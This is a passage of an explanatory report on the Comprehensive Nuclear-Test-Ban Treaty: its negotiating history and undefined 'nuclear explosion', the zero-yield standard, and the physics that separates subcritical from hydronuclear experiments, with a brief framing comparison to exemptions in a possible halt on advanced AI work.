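# Subcritical Experiments and Stockpile Stewardship under the Nuclear Test Ban, with Lessons for AI Testing Exemptions

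## How nuclear weapons are tested and what the test ban forbids

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere, for both military and civil purposes. It has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, and its text does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States, and by most accounts Russia, still carry out experiments with plutonium and chemical explosives at their old test sites to keep ageing warheads in service. Governments have argued for thirty years about which experiments are permitted and how outsiders could verify compliance. An agreement to halt work on the most capable AI models would raise much the same argument if it allowed maintenance and safety testing.

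### Fission, yield and the two stages of a warhead

A nuclear weapon draws its energy first from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones and releases two or three neutrons. These can split more nuclei, creating a chain reaction, but many escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. If each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction is subcritical and dies away. If the average is exactly one, the reaction holds steady, as in a power reactor. If it is more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows exponentially.

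A chain reaction in compressed plutonium grows very fast, with each generation of fissions lasting around ten billionths of a second. In a simplified case where every fission causes two more, the eightieth generation would split about 2^80 nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of plutonium, less than a millionth of a second after the start. Half of the energy would come out in the last generation, and a reaction that stopped ten generations early would release about a thousandth as much.

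Physicists state this energy, the yield, as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. A kilogram of plutonium would release somewhat under 20 kilotons if it fissioned completely. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

Critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, and it depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings. For a bare sphere of plutonium at ordinary density, it is around 10 kilograms. Surrounding the sphere with a shell that reflects neutrons lowers this figure, and so does compressing the plutonium. Doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter. A lump of plutonium that is subcritical at ordinary density can therefore become supercritical if compressed enough.

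Modern warheads explode in two stages. The first stage, the primary, has a plutonium core called the pit, surrounded by chemical high explosive. The explosive drives the pit inwards until it turns supercritical. A small amount of deuterium and tritium gas, two heavy forms of hydrogen, then fuses inside the pit and releases a burst of neutrons, which speeds up the fission. X-rays from the primary fill the casing and compress the second stage, the secondary, where fusion and further fission release most of the yield. If the primary falls short of its intended yield, the secondary may not ignite, so worries about old warheads tend to centre on the pit and the explosive around it.

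### What the explosions were for

Early test crews fired devices on towers and barges, or dropped them from aircraft. Most testing later moved underground. Engineers lowered the device and a rack of instruments down a shaft, typically several hundred metres deep, and filled the shaft with gravel and sealing plugs. The detectors had to send their readings up cables before the explosion destroyed them. Afterwards a crew drilled into the melted rock to collect samples, and chemists worked out the yield from the mixture of fission products and unburnt fuel in them.

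Much of this effort went into new designs. A designer who wanted a lighter primary, or a different yield in the same casing, could not be sure of the result without a test explosion. A smaller part of the programme was testing weapons from the stockpile to see whether they still worked. Safety tests checked that an accident, such as a fire or a fall that set off the chemical explosive at a single point, would not start a significant nuclear reaction. In weapon-effects tests, the armed forces exposed satellites, missile parts and other equipment to the blast and radiation.

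The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, counts 2,055 nuclear tests by eight states, according to *Good news*, a CNN report (Lendon, 2026). The table below uses the report's country figures, which add up to 2,056.

| State | Tests | First test | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 1949 | October 1990 | Signed; ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 |
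| France | 210 | 1960 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 1964 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | September 2017 | Not signed |
| India | 3 | 1974 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | May 1998 | Not signed |

Britain held 24 of its 45 tests jointly with the United States, and the American total excludes them (Congressional Research Service, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2016). Nearly all nuclear testing took place before the CTBT. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing for the treaty, told the UN General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear test explosions in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all of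 them. No state is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon since September 2017, and that gap of more than nine years is the longest since 1945.

### The limits from 1963 to 1996

Fallout from the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s set off protests around the world, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to improve relations. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It eliminated most of the fallout but did little to slow the arms race. *30 years later* (2026), a retrospective by IPPNW, an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, notes that the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons. France and China never joined the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and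 China until 1980.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same cap to explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, since these can also provide information useful for weapon design. President Carter left both unratified because he hoped for a complete ban. He pulled back when agreement on one seemed near, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to arguments that testing was still necessary to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. The two treaties were not ratified until 1990, after negotiators had added new verification rules. Enforcing a cap requires each side to measure the other's yields, while a complete ban requires a decision about how small a release of nuclear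 energy still counts as an explosion.

The end of the Cold War removed much of the demand for new warheads, and governments began to stop testing voluntarily. Their promises not to test, called testing moratoria, are separate from the CTBT. The Soviet Union conducted its last test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026) reports that the test used eight charges with a yield of 70 kilotons. France stopped in April 1992 but resumed for a final series in 1995 and 1996. In the United States, Congress forced a halt through a law that President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992. The law banned testing until July 1993, set conditions on any resumption, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Britain had tested only in Nevada for decades, so it had to stop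 as well.

President Clinton then had to decide whether to ask Congress for more tests. In July 1993 he conceded that they would help safety and reliability, but judged that the damage to non-proliferation would outweigh this. He extended the moratorium, and in January 1995 he extended it again, this time to last until a comprehensive treaty took effect. He also promised to find other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons, which led to stockpile stewardship, the American programme of inspection, experiments and computer simulation.

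Diplomats negotiated the CTBT at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. India refused to consent, so the talks ended in August 1996 without an agreed text. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by vote and did so on 10 September. President Clinton signed it two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

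The treaty's central obligation, Article I, commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (as reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Each party must also prevent such explosions on territory under its control and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere. The article sets no threshold in kilotons or in grams. The United States reads it as a zero-yield standard, which rules out any explosive experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The article does not restrict possessing warheads, designing them on computers, manufacturing new ones, or conducting experiments in which only chemical explosives release energy.

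### Why the treaty is not in force

The CTBT can take effect only after 44 states listed by name in its second annex have ratified it, that is, confirmed their signature through their own constitutional procedure. Most treaties require only a certain number of ratifications, from any states. All 44 took part in the negotiations of 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996)*, a reference page of the Atomic Archive, gives the full list, which includes Bangladesh and Peru as well as every nuclear-armed state. The negotiators wanted a ban that would bind everyone able to build a bomb. As a result, any one of the 44 could hold up the treaty for all the others, and India, which had objected to this clause, has done so from the start.

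Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). (The CTBTO is the treaty's organisation in Vienna, for now a preparatory commission.) *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a background note in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, still gave 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in mid-November. Of the 44 states whose ratification is required, 35 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The CTBTO counts all nine as missing, but some sources count eight, including Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), which still lists Russia among the ratifiers.

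The American refusal to ratify the treaty dates from 1999. Clinton had sent it to the Senate two years earlier, where Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up. Democrats pressed for a debate, and on 30 September 1999 the Republican leadership suddenly offered one, with a vote to follow within two weeks. Supporters soon saw that they were far short of the 67 votes needed. Senators on both sides tried to postpone the vote, but the timetable had been set by unanimous consent, and several opponents refused to change it. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator answering "present". President Obama promised in 2009 to try again but never asked for a vote. Donald Trump's first administration declared that it would not seek ratification, and Joe Biden's formally reversed that position, with no practical result.

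Russia ratified the CTBT in June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. It kept its signature and said it would not test as long as the United States did not. In December 2023, it completed its part of the International Monitoring System, the treaty's network of stations that detect vibrations and airborne radioactive material from nuclear explosions. The revocation looks more like a gesture at Washington than preparation to leave the treaty, though it also removed one legal obstacle to a Russian test.

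### What binds states in the meantime

Signing a treaty has some legal force even without ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. A nuclear test explosion would plainly defeat the purpose of a test ban. The last condition weakens this duty, because a lawyer could argue that a government makes its intention clear by announcing that it will not seek ratification. The United States has also never ratified the Vienna Convention, although it treats much of it as customary law. Neither Washington nor Moscow has formally withdrawn its signature from the test ban, so the better reading is that the duty still holds for both. The duty does not apply to India or Pakistan, which have only their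 own moratoria. UN Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea to test.

The older treaties remain in force, so any new American or Russian test would have to be underground and below 150 kilotons. The 1992 American statute gives less protection than it seems to, because it banned tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India and Pakistan both did in 1998.

Verification is only partly in place. The monitoring network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, and they send data to Vienna every day. On-site inspections, in which an international team would search the place of a suspected test, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Floyd makes this point in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview from Namibia. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection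 there in November 2026, at a site with no nuclear material. The treaty's Executive Council, which would receive inspection requests, does not exist yet.

The moratoria are therefore the main restraint on testing by the large nuclear powers, and they have looked less secure since Trump and Vladimir Putin both ordered preparations for testing in late 2025. Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the international organisations in Vienna, said in November 2026 that Russia was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States or anyone else tested. Days later the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026),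 has no clause on testing.

A recurring argument in Washington for keeping the option to test is that the United States might find a fault in an important warhead that it could not diagnose or repair without a nuclear test. In 2007 Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, gave this reason for refusing to guarantee the moratorium, though she supported it. The states that stopped testing kept their warheads, and the plutonium, explosives and electronics inside them are ageing, so their weapons laboratories had to find a way to keep the warheads working without exploding any.

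## How the zero-yield standard was agreed and left out of the treaty text

The CTBT does not define "nuclear explosion", and what a weapons laboratory may do at a test site depends on the meaning of that term. Article I bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording taken from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which also lacks a definition. The negotiators dropped the older treaty's list of environments so that the ban would apply everywhere, and kept "any other nuclear explosion" so that no state could pass off a weapon test as an excavation. The wording plainly covers a 10-kiloton blast in a shaft, but it is much less clear whether it covers an experiment in which chemical explosives compress a small piece of plutonium and fission adds the energy of a few grams of TNT.

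### What each nuclear power wanted to keep

The talks opened in Geneva in January 1994. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers discussed the limits of the ban in closed meetings, under the heading "activities not prohibited". *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) is the fullest account of their bargaining. Johnson reported on the talks for a group of British non-governmental organisations and later interviewed several of the chief negotiators. Because the five never discussed their preferred yields in open session, her figures need to be checked against another source. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) provides a check from the time. Cochran and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and wrote in April 1995, when the five were still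 far from agreement.

| State | Yield it wanted to keep | What tests at that yield could offer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Safety tests and some measurements of how a chain reaction starts |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kg | The same, with clearer signals and more room for error |
| Russia | 10 tons | Lighter and more efficient fission weapons |
| France | 100–300 tons | Study of the fusion that boosts a modern primary |
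| China | Perhaps 500 tons, if the treaty had a threshold at all | Trials of new low-yield or miniature warheads |

The two accounts agree on the American, British and Russian figures. Cochran and Paine give 100 to 200 tons for France, so the upper end is uncertain. Only Johnson gives a figure for the Chinese position, and she hedges it.

The American figure of four pounds of TNT, or 1.8 kilograms, came from a safety rule. A US warhead counts as "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off its explosive at a single point has less than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear yield above that amount. The Clinton administration considered a one-kiloton threshold in 1993 but chose a comprehensive ban instead, treating any yield up to 1.8 kilograms as zero. This definition would have allowed hydronuclear experiments, in which the chain reaction becomes slightly supercritical and releases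 a very small fission yield.

Russia and France were asking for yields about 5,000 to 100,000 times larger. France had not yet perfected its computer simulations and wanted a way to collect data for them. China officially wanted to ban every weapon test that released any nuclear energy, but to exempt explosions for peaceful purposes. Cochran and Paine reported that if the others secured a threshold, China would want a high one to make up for its weaker computer modelling.

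In Johnson's account, four of the five preferred to leave "nuclear explosion" undefined because the ambiguity would make room for low-yield tests. China pressed for precise language. Its ambassador, Hou Zhitong, warned in March 1994 against loopholes that would lead to "different interpretations, misunderstandings or disputes in the future". The plan was for the five to agree privately on what the treaty permitted. The chairman of the conference would then read their understanding into the negotiating record as the authoritative interpretation. Cochran and Paine doubted this would work, because the interpretation would not bind other parties if they objected when the chairman read it out.

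### From a threshold to zero

Australia tabled the wording that became Article I in March 1995. Britain accepted it on 6 April and dropped the demand it had shared with France for occasional safety tests in exceptional circumstances. Its ambassador, Sir Michael Weston, added that the article should not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable, which observers took as a reference to hydronuclear experiments. So in the spring of 1995 a government could accept the present wording of Article I and still expect to carry out small nuclear tests.

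That position soon became harder to defend. On 11 May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely and promised to complete a test ban by 1996. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later, and on 13 June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume testing. In Washington, the Pentagon and Robert Bell of the National Security Council were pressing for a threshold of 500 tons, which the Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed. Cochran and Paine had warned in April that senior officials favoured 300 tons and were waiting until the extension conference ended to push for it.

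A meeting in Geneva on 27 June showed that the non-nuclear states would no longer accept any threshold. Johnson thinks many of them would have tolerated hydronuclear experiments a year earlier in return for a quick treaty. The nuclear powers had spent that year disagreeing with one another, and France and Britain had worked to slow the talks.

The American case for 500 tons rested on keeping the stockpile safe and reliable. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to examine it. JASON's report came out on 4 August, during a Senate debate on testing, and concluded that explosions below a kiloton would be only marginally useful for stockpile safety. It helped O'Leary and her allies answer the Pentagon on technical grounds. Cochran and Paine had reached a similar view about the smallest tests, arguing that any fault big enough to show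 up in a hydronuclear experiment would also show up when technicians took a warhead apart, inspected it and X-rayed it.

France was the first to say it would accept the Australian text. Yves Doutrieux, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced this in a radio interview on 9 August. Asked whether it meant zero and ruled out hydronuclear tests, he confirmed "zero". The French ambassador told the conference the next day. On 11 August President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" and quoted the Australian wording. He attached six conditions, including money for stockpile stewardship, a basic capability to resume testing, and readiness to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a critical warhead.

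French diplomats claimed credit for the breakthrough. Johnson, who had once run Greenpeace's test-ban campaign, gives more credit to public protest, including boycotts of French wine and more than 35,000 letters and messages to the White House and the Department of Energy. The timing fits both accounts. France also gave up less than it seemed to, because Chirac had promised to sign only after a last series of tests, and France carried out six before it stopped.

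Britain, which depended on the Nevada site, followed in September. Russia was angry and took longer. In October 1995 Clinton announced, with President Boris Yeltsin beside him, that both supported a zero-yield ban. Yeltsin said in April 1996 that everyone had agreed to ban tests of any size, and Ambassador Grigori Berdennikov made Russia's position formal on 14 May. China had agreed at the end of March. Its delegation welcomed the others' change of mind and withdrew the phrase "release of nuclear energy" from its own draft, since delegations now appeared to agree that the Australian text meant zero yield.

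Until June, China insisted that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada then helped China draft a compromise, under which the treaty bans these explosions but a review conference may consider allowing them. Allowing them would require consensus and a formal amendment, so a single party could block the change.

### The American list of permitted work

The US government set out its reading in *Article I*, part of an article-by-article analysis of the treaty. The United States had decided at the outset that a technical definition was "unnecessary, and probably would be problematic". The analysis gives little further explanation. When the talks began, the United States was counting a yield of 1.8 kilograms as zero, and the history suggests that it avoided a definition because one would have made that figure public.

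On the American reading, Article I bans nuclear explosions and leaves alone other activities that release nuclear energy. The examples of permitted work are:

- computer modelling
- experiments with fast burst and pulse reactors, which produce short bursts of fission without exploding
- experiments at pulsed power facilities, which release stored electrical energy in very short bursts
- inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a small fuel capsule
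- research on the properties of materials, including explosives and fissile metals
- hydrodynamic experiments, which use explosives to study how weapon materials flow, including subcritical experiments with fissile material

The government described the list as illustrative, so an activity missing from it is not necessarily illegal. In a separate passage on the weapons themselves, the government said it understands the treaty to allow the design, development, production and remanufacture of warheads, the replacement of parts, and changes to weapons, as long as none of this involves a nuclear explosion.

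States may also prepare for a test. Germany and Sweden proposed a ban on preparations, which would have let inspectors act before an explosion, but the negotiators rejected it as unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify. According to the analysis, the United States also wanted to keep the ability to resume testing if it ever withdrew. Iran's proposal to close the test sites failed as well, after the United States replied that they were also research laboratories. A state can therefore dig new tunnels and install instruments at a test site without breaching Article I, though another party could ask for an explanation.

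### Why zero cannot mean zero energy

Plutonium constantly releases some nuclear energy. Weapons-grade plutonium contains a few per cent of plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. Whether in storage or in an experiment, a kilogram of the metal undergoes tens of thousands of these spontaneous fissions every second, which together release about a millionth of a joule. The old American limit of 1.8 kilograms of TNT is more than seven million joules.

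In a subcritical experiment, neutrons from the plutonium's spontaneous fissions cause further fissions before the chain dies away. The compressed plutonium therefore releases slightly more energy than it would at rest, but there is no nuclear explosion. A literal ban on any release of nuclear energy would rule out every such experiment and, if read strictly enough, storing plutonium as well.

Some statements from 1995 ignored the small release of nuclear energy in subcritical experiments. When Britain accepted zero yield, Weston told the conference that the treaty should permit no test explosion involving a release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small". Taken literally, his words ruled out subcritical experiments, yet he attached the same conditions about maintaining the stockpile as the United States had. The American standard avoids this problem because it depends on whether the chain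 reaction becomes supercritical, not on how much energy it releases.

### Whether the other powers share the standard

The State Department has long maintained that the negotiating states had a common understanding of the ban. The government paper *Article I* traces that understanding to Clinton's announcement of August 1995, and says every party clearly understood afterward that the United States would continue its stewardship experiments. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, went further in October 1999, when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to a ban that covered hydronuclear experiments, however small the yield.

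These claims are separate, and the evidence is stronger for Washington's right to conduct subcritical experiments. In November 1995 the Department of Energy announced that it would carry out such experiments with plutonium in Nevada, starting in June 1996. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva. Indonesia had proposed that the treaty cover the experiments, but withdrew the proposal "for the sake of consensus", according to a later Indonesian statement cited in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?* (Evans, 2020). The delegations knew about the experiments and argued about them before adopting a text that did not mention them, so none could easily claim afterwards that Article I had forbidden them.

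The claim that everyone gave up hydronuclear experiments depends on what each government said. China's record is fairly clear, because it had asked for a strict ban on weapon tests from the start and dropped its own phrase only when the others seemed to agree. Russia's record is less clear. Berdennikov accepted a ban on explosions of every size "without any 'thresholds'", but he also told the conference that Russia had always opposed thresholds. Johnson notes that this surprised his colleagues, since Russia had been defending 10-ton tests in the closed meetings. If Russia had seen no conflict between those positions in 1994, its rejection of thresholds in 1996 may not have ruled out every small test, because a ban on explosions of any size doesn't define what counts as an explosion.

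Berdennikov also accepted the text on the understanding that it did not contradict the 1963 treaty. Early in the talks, Vladimir Iakimets, a Russian adviser to the anti-testing movement, had warned that a lawyer might use the older wording to exempt a contained test in a laboratory above ground, because it would be neither underground nor in the atmosphere. Berdennikov's statement covered tests "in any environment", which seems to close that gap. France and the United States had by then said publicly that the Australian text excluded low-yield testing, and Johnson records no Russian objection to that reading. Russia most likely did accept the American standard, but this is an inference from the order of events, and no document agreed by the five confirms it.

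In 2009, opponents of ratification on a congressional commission on nuclear strategy argued that, without an agreed definition of a nuclear explosion, other states could read the treaty to permit tests with yields of up to hundreds of tons. That figure is implausible because it contradicts what all five nuclear-weapon states said after August 1995. The criticism is stronger for yields equivalent to a few grams or kilograms of TNT, where a government might sincerely believe that its experiment was not an explosion. American charges that Russia and China have conducted such tests depend partly on this uncertainty about what counts as an explosion.

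International law only partly settles what the treaty bans. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Evans starts from dictionaries, which describe an explosion as a violent burst of energy, and concludes that Article I bans testing a complete nuclear device that explodes, at any yield. Under this reading, computer simulations and subcritical experiments are clearly outside the ban. The reading is less useful for a hydronuclear experiment, in which most of the fissile material may be missing and the chemical explosive does nearly all the damage. The negotiating history, including the statements of 1995 and 1996, may help resolve this ambiguity.

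### Whether a definition would have helped

The practical argument for leaving a threshold out of the treaty text is that the five nuclear-weapon states could not have agreed on a number. Their opening positions ran from 1.8 kilograms (four pounds) to perhaps 500 tons, and any threshold would have favored some of them over others. A threshold would also have created a right to test up to it, and designers cannot always predict a test's yield. Cochran and Paine point out that some American safety tests overshot the four-pound limit by tens or hundreds of tons. Inspectors would have had trouble verifying a threshold, because preparations for a small underground test can look like those for a large one.

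If the treaty had listed forbidden experiments, weapons designers would also have looked for methods missing from the list, and a state could have argued that anything unlisted was legal. General wording can cover techniques that nobody had thought of in 1996.

Drafts from the time show how hard it was to write a zero-yield standard into the treaty. Cochran and Paine proposed a ban on any release of nuclear energy "exceeding X grams" from the deliberate compression of fissile or fusion material with chemical explosives. They left X blank and put the whole phrase in brackets. filling in a number would have made the draft a threshold treaty, but removing the phrase would have banned subcritical experiments too, because spontaneous fissions release some nuclear energy during them. India offered its own version at the June 1995 meeting, which had no number and added "or other means" after the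 mention of chemical explosives. That addition would have banned laser fusion, which India wanted to develop. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the text, and no Western delegation took up India's invitation to improve it.

Still, Hou Zhitong's warning about future disputes proved correct, and a definition did not have to contain a number. The conference could have adopted the American criterion of a supercritical chain reaction. If that was too technical for the treaty, the five could have put it in a joint statement. They had planned such a statement while bargaining over larger yields, and after August 1995 they had much less to disagree about.

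Leaving the definition out of Article I was reasonable. Failing to record a joint interpretation elsewhere is harder to defend, though trying to do so was risky. Russia took nine months to formally accept the Australian text, and it might have refused a more precise one. At the end of 1995, with less than a year until the deadline, the draft treaty still had more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The negotiators finished the treaty in time, but left later governments to argue about the smallest experiments with no stronger record than speeches to cite.

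### Attempts to ban weapon development

India, Indonesia and several other states wanted the treaty to stop the improvement of nuclear weapons by any method, not just to limit the size of explosions. In 1995 Indonesia formally proposed banning all nuclear weapons testing, explosive or not, including supercomputer simulations. Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to be India's prime minister, told a UN committee that October that refining warheads with new technology would violate the spirit of a test ban. In early 1996 India proposed treaty language against the qualitative development of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the treaty's entry into force to depend on a commitment to disarm within ten years.

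The nuclear powers would not accept this, because they had agreed to give up explosions on the condition that their laboratories could carry on with other work. Johnson reads the Indian proposals partly as preparation for refusing the treaty. India did refuse it that summer, and its 1998 nuclear tests support her reading. But states with no weapons programme raised the same objection, so it did not depend on India's motives. The objection survives in the treaty's preamble, which describes the end of nuclear explosions as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". A preamble can guide the interpretation of a treaty, but it creates no duty to stop designing warheads.

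Non-nuclear states returned to the question two decades later with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017 and which came into force in January 2021. Its parties commit never to "develop, test, produce, manufacture" or possess a nuclear weapon or any other nuclear explosive device. The word "explosion" does not appear after "test", and Evans examines whether this extends the ban to subcritical experiments.

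The drafting history contains evidence both for and against reading the 2017 treaty as a ban on subcritical tests. The first draft, in May 2017, used the wording of the 1996 test ban. Brazil, Cuba and Ecuador wanted something broader, while Sweden and Mexico wanted no clause on testing because they feared it would undermine the 1996 treaty. The final text was a compromise that left out the reference to explosions, and some lawyers argue that the negotiators must have meant this to widen the ban. But Ecuador had asked for an explicit mention of subcritical tests and did not get one, although a 1997 model disarmament convention offered wording for it. The negotiating states still disagreed afterwards about what the treaty covers. Cuba declared on ratifying that it covers subcritical tests and computer simulation, and Nigeria took a similar position. Kazakhstan's delegate said that the treaty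 should have included subcritical tests, which implies that it did not.

Evans concludes that it is uncertain whether "test" covers these experiments, and finds a firmer basis for prohibiting them in the word "develop". In ordinary usage, developing a weapon includes the work that leads up to a finished device. A subcritical experiment on a new design would clearly count as development. One that only checked the condition of old plutonium might not, but the 2017 treaty bars its parties from possessing warheads, so they would have none to maintain. None of the states that carry out subcritical experiments has joined the treaty.

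## The physical difference between subcritical and hydronuclear experiments

A subcritical experiment and a hydronuclear one can look the same from outside. In both, chemical explosives compress fissile material, neutrons start a chain reaction in it, and the material then expands until the reaction stops. The American zero-yield standard distinguishes them only by whether the chain reaction ever grows. Physicists can state this criterion exactly, but it does not correspond neatly to the amount of energy released.

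### Growth rate and yield

The property is the growth rate of the neutron population, written α (alpha). If N is the number of neutrons in the material at time t, then

dN/dt = α(t) N(t)

The left side is the rate at which N changes. The reaction is supercritical when α is positive and subcritical when α is negative. A constant α of +1 per microsecond (a millionth of a second) multiplies the number of neutrons by about 2.7 every microsecond, and an α of −1 per microsecond divides it by the same factor.

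The value of α depends on the material's composition, mass and density, and on any neutron reflector around it. As de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues explain in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), α rises during an experiment as the explosives compress the plutonium, then falls as the plutonium expands. It briefly exceeds zero around maximum compression in a supercritical test but stays below zero throughout a subcritical one. Unclassified publications rarely show the actual curve of α over time.

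Every fission adds to the yield, so the yield depends on the whole history of α and not just its peak. The same paper gives an approximate formula:

Y = E_f × F₀ × ∫₀ᵀ exp( ∫₀ᵗ α(t′) dt′ ) dt

Y is the yield, E_f is the energy from one fission (about 30 trillionths of a joule), F₀ is the fission rate at the start, and T is the time by which expansion has effectively ended the reaction. The inner integral adds up α from the start to time t. The exponential of that sum is the factor by which the fission rate has grown or shrunk by time t, and the outer integral adds up the fissions over the whole experiment. The paper calls F₀ the number of initial fissions, but the units work only if it is a rate.

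The example below shows that an experiment's criticality does not always predict its yield. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and describe no real device. Both experiments last one microsecond, and α is constant in each.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| α | −1 per microsecond | +1 per microsecond |
| Fission rate at the start | 1,000,000 per microsecond | 1,000 per microsecond |
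| Fission rate at the end | 368,000 per microsecond | 2,718 per microsecond |
| Total fissions | 632,000 | 1,718 |
| Under the zero-yield standard | Permitted | Forbidden |

Experiment A is subcritical and experiment B is supercritical, but A releases almost 370 times as much energy, only because it started with a thousand times as many fissions.

This reversal disappears quickly as α rises. If experiment B had an α of 10 per microsecond, it would produce 2.2 million fissions and overtake experiment A. At 20 per microsecond it would produce 24 billion, so doubling α would multiply the yield by about 11,000. This is why supercritical tests usually release far more energy than subcritical ones. Designers also find it hard to aim for a particular small yield, because a modest error in predicting α produces a very large error in the yield.

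The formula also limits the yield of subcritical experiments. If α never rises above zero, the fission rate never exceeds its starting value, so the total number of fissions cannot exceed the starting rate multiplied by the duration. To get more energy, experimenters have to start with more neutrons. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues put the practical limit at a few tens of grams of TNT and treat anything above it as certainly supercritical. That limit presumably depends on the available neutron sources, since the formula does not set it. Below the limit, the yield alone is not enough to determine whether an experiment became supercritical.

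### The energies involved

Planned American subcritical experiments would release far less energy than the old American limit for hydronuclear experiments, which was one pound of TNT. They would produce about 10 billion fissions, according to *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023). That would release about 0.3 joules, equal to roughly 0.1 milligrams of TNT and enough to lift an apple 30 centimetres. The monitoring network can usually detect an explosion of about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffles it in a large cavity.

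| Energy | TNT equivalent | Multiple of a planned subcritical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Planned US subcritical experiment | 0.1 milligrams | 1 |
| Practical ceiling for a subcritical test | A few tens of grams | A few hundred thousand |
| US hydronuclear limit, 1959–1961 | 1 pound (0.45 kilograms) | 4.5 million |
| Usual global detection threshold | 100 tons | 1 trillion |
| Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons | 150 trillion |

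The global network's detection threshold is about 220,000 times the old American limit of one pound. A state could therefore exceed that limit by a factor of 100,000 and still expect the network to miss the test, although seismic stations near the former test sites can detect smaller explosions.

These yields consume almost none of the fissile material. A yield equivalent to two kilograms of TNT requires only about 0.12 milligrams of uranium or plutonium to fission, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. Nearly all the plutonium in a hydronuclear experiment remains afterward, though melted or scattered. This leftover plutonium later became a security problem at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

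### The American experiments during the first moratorium

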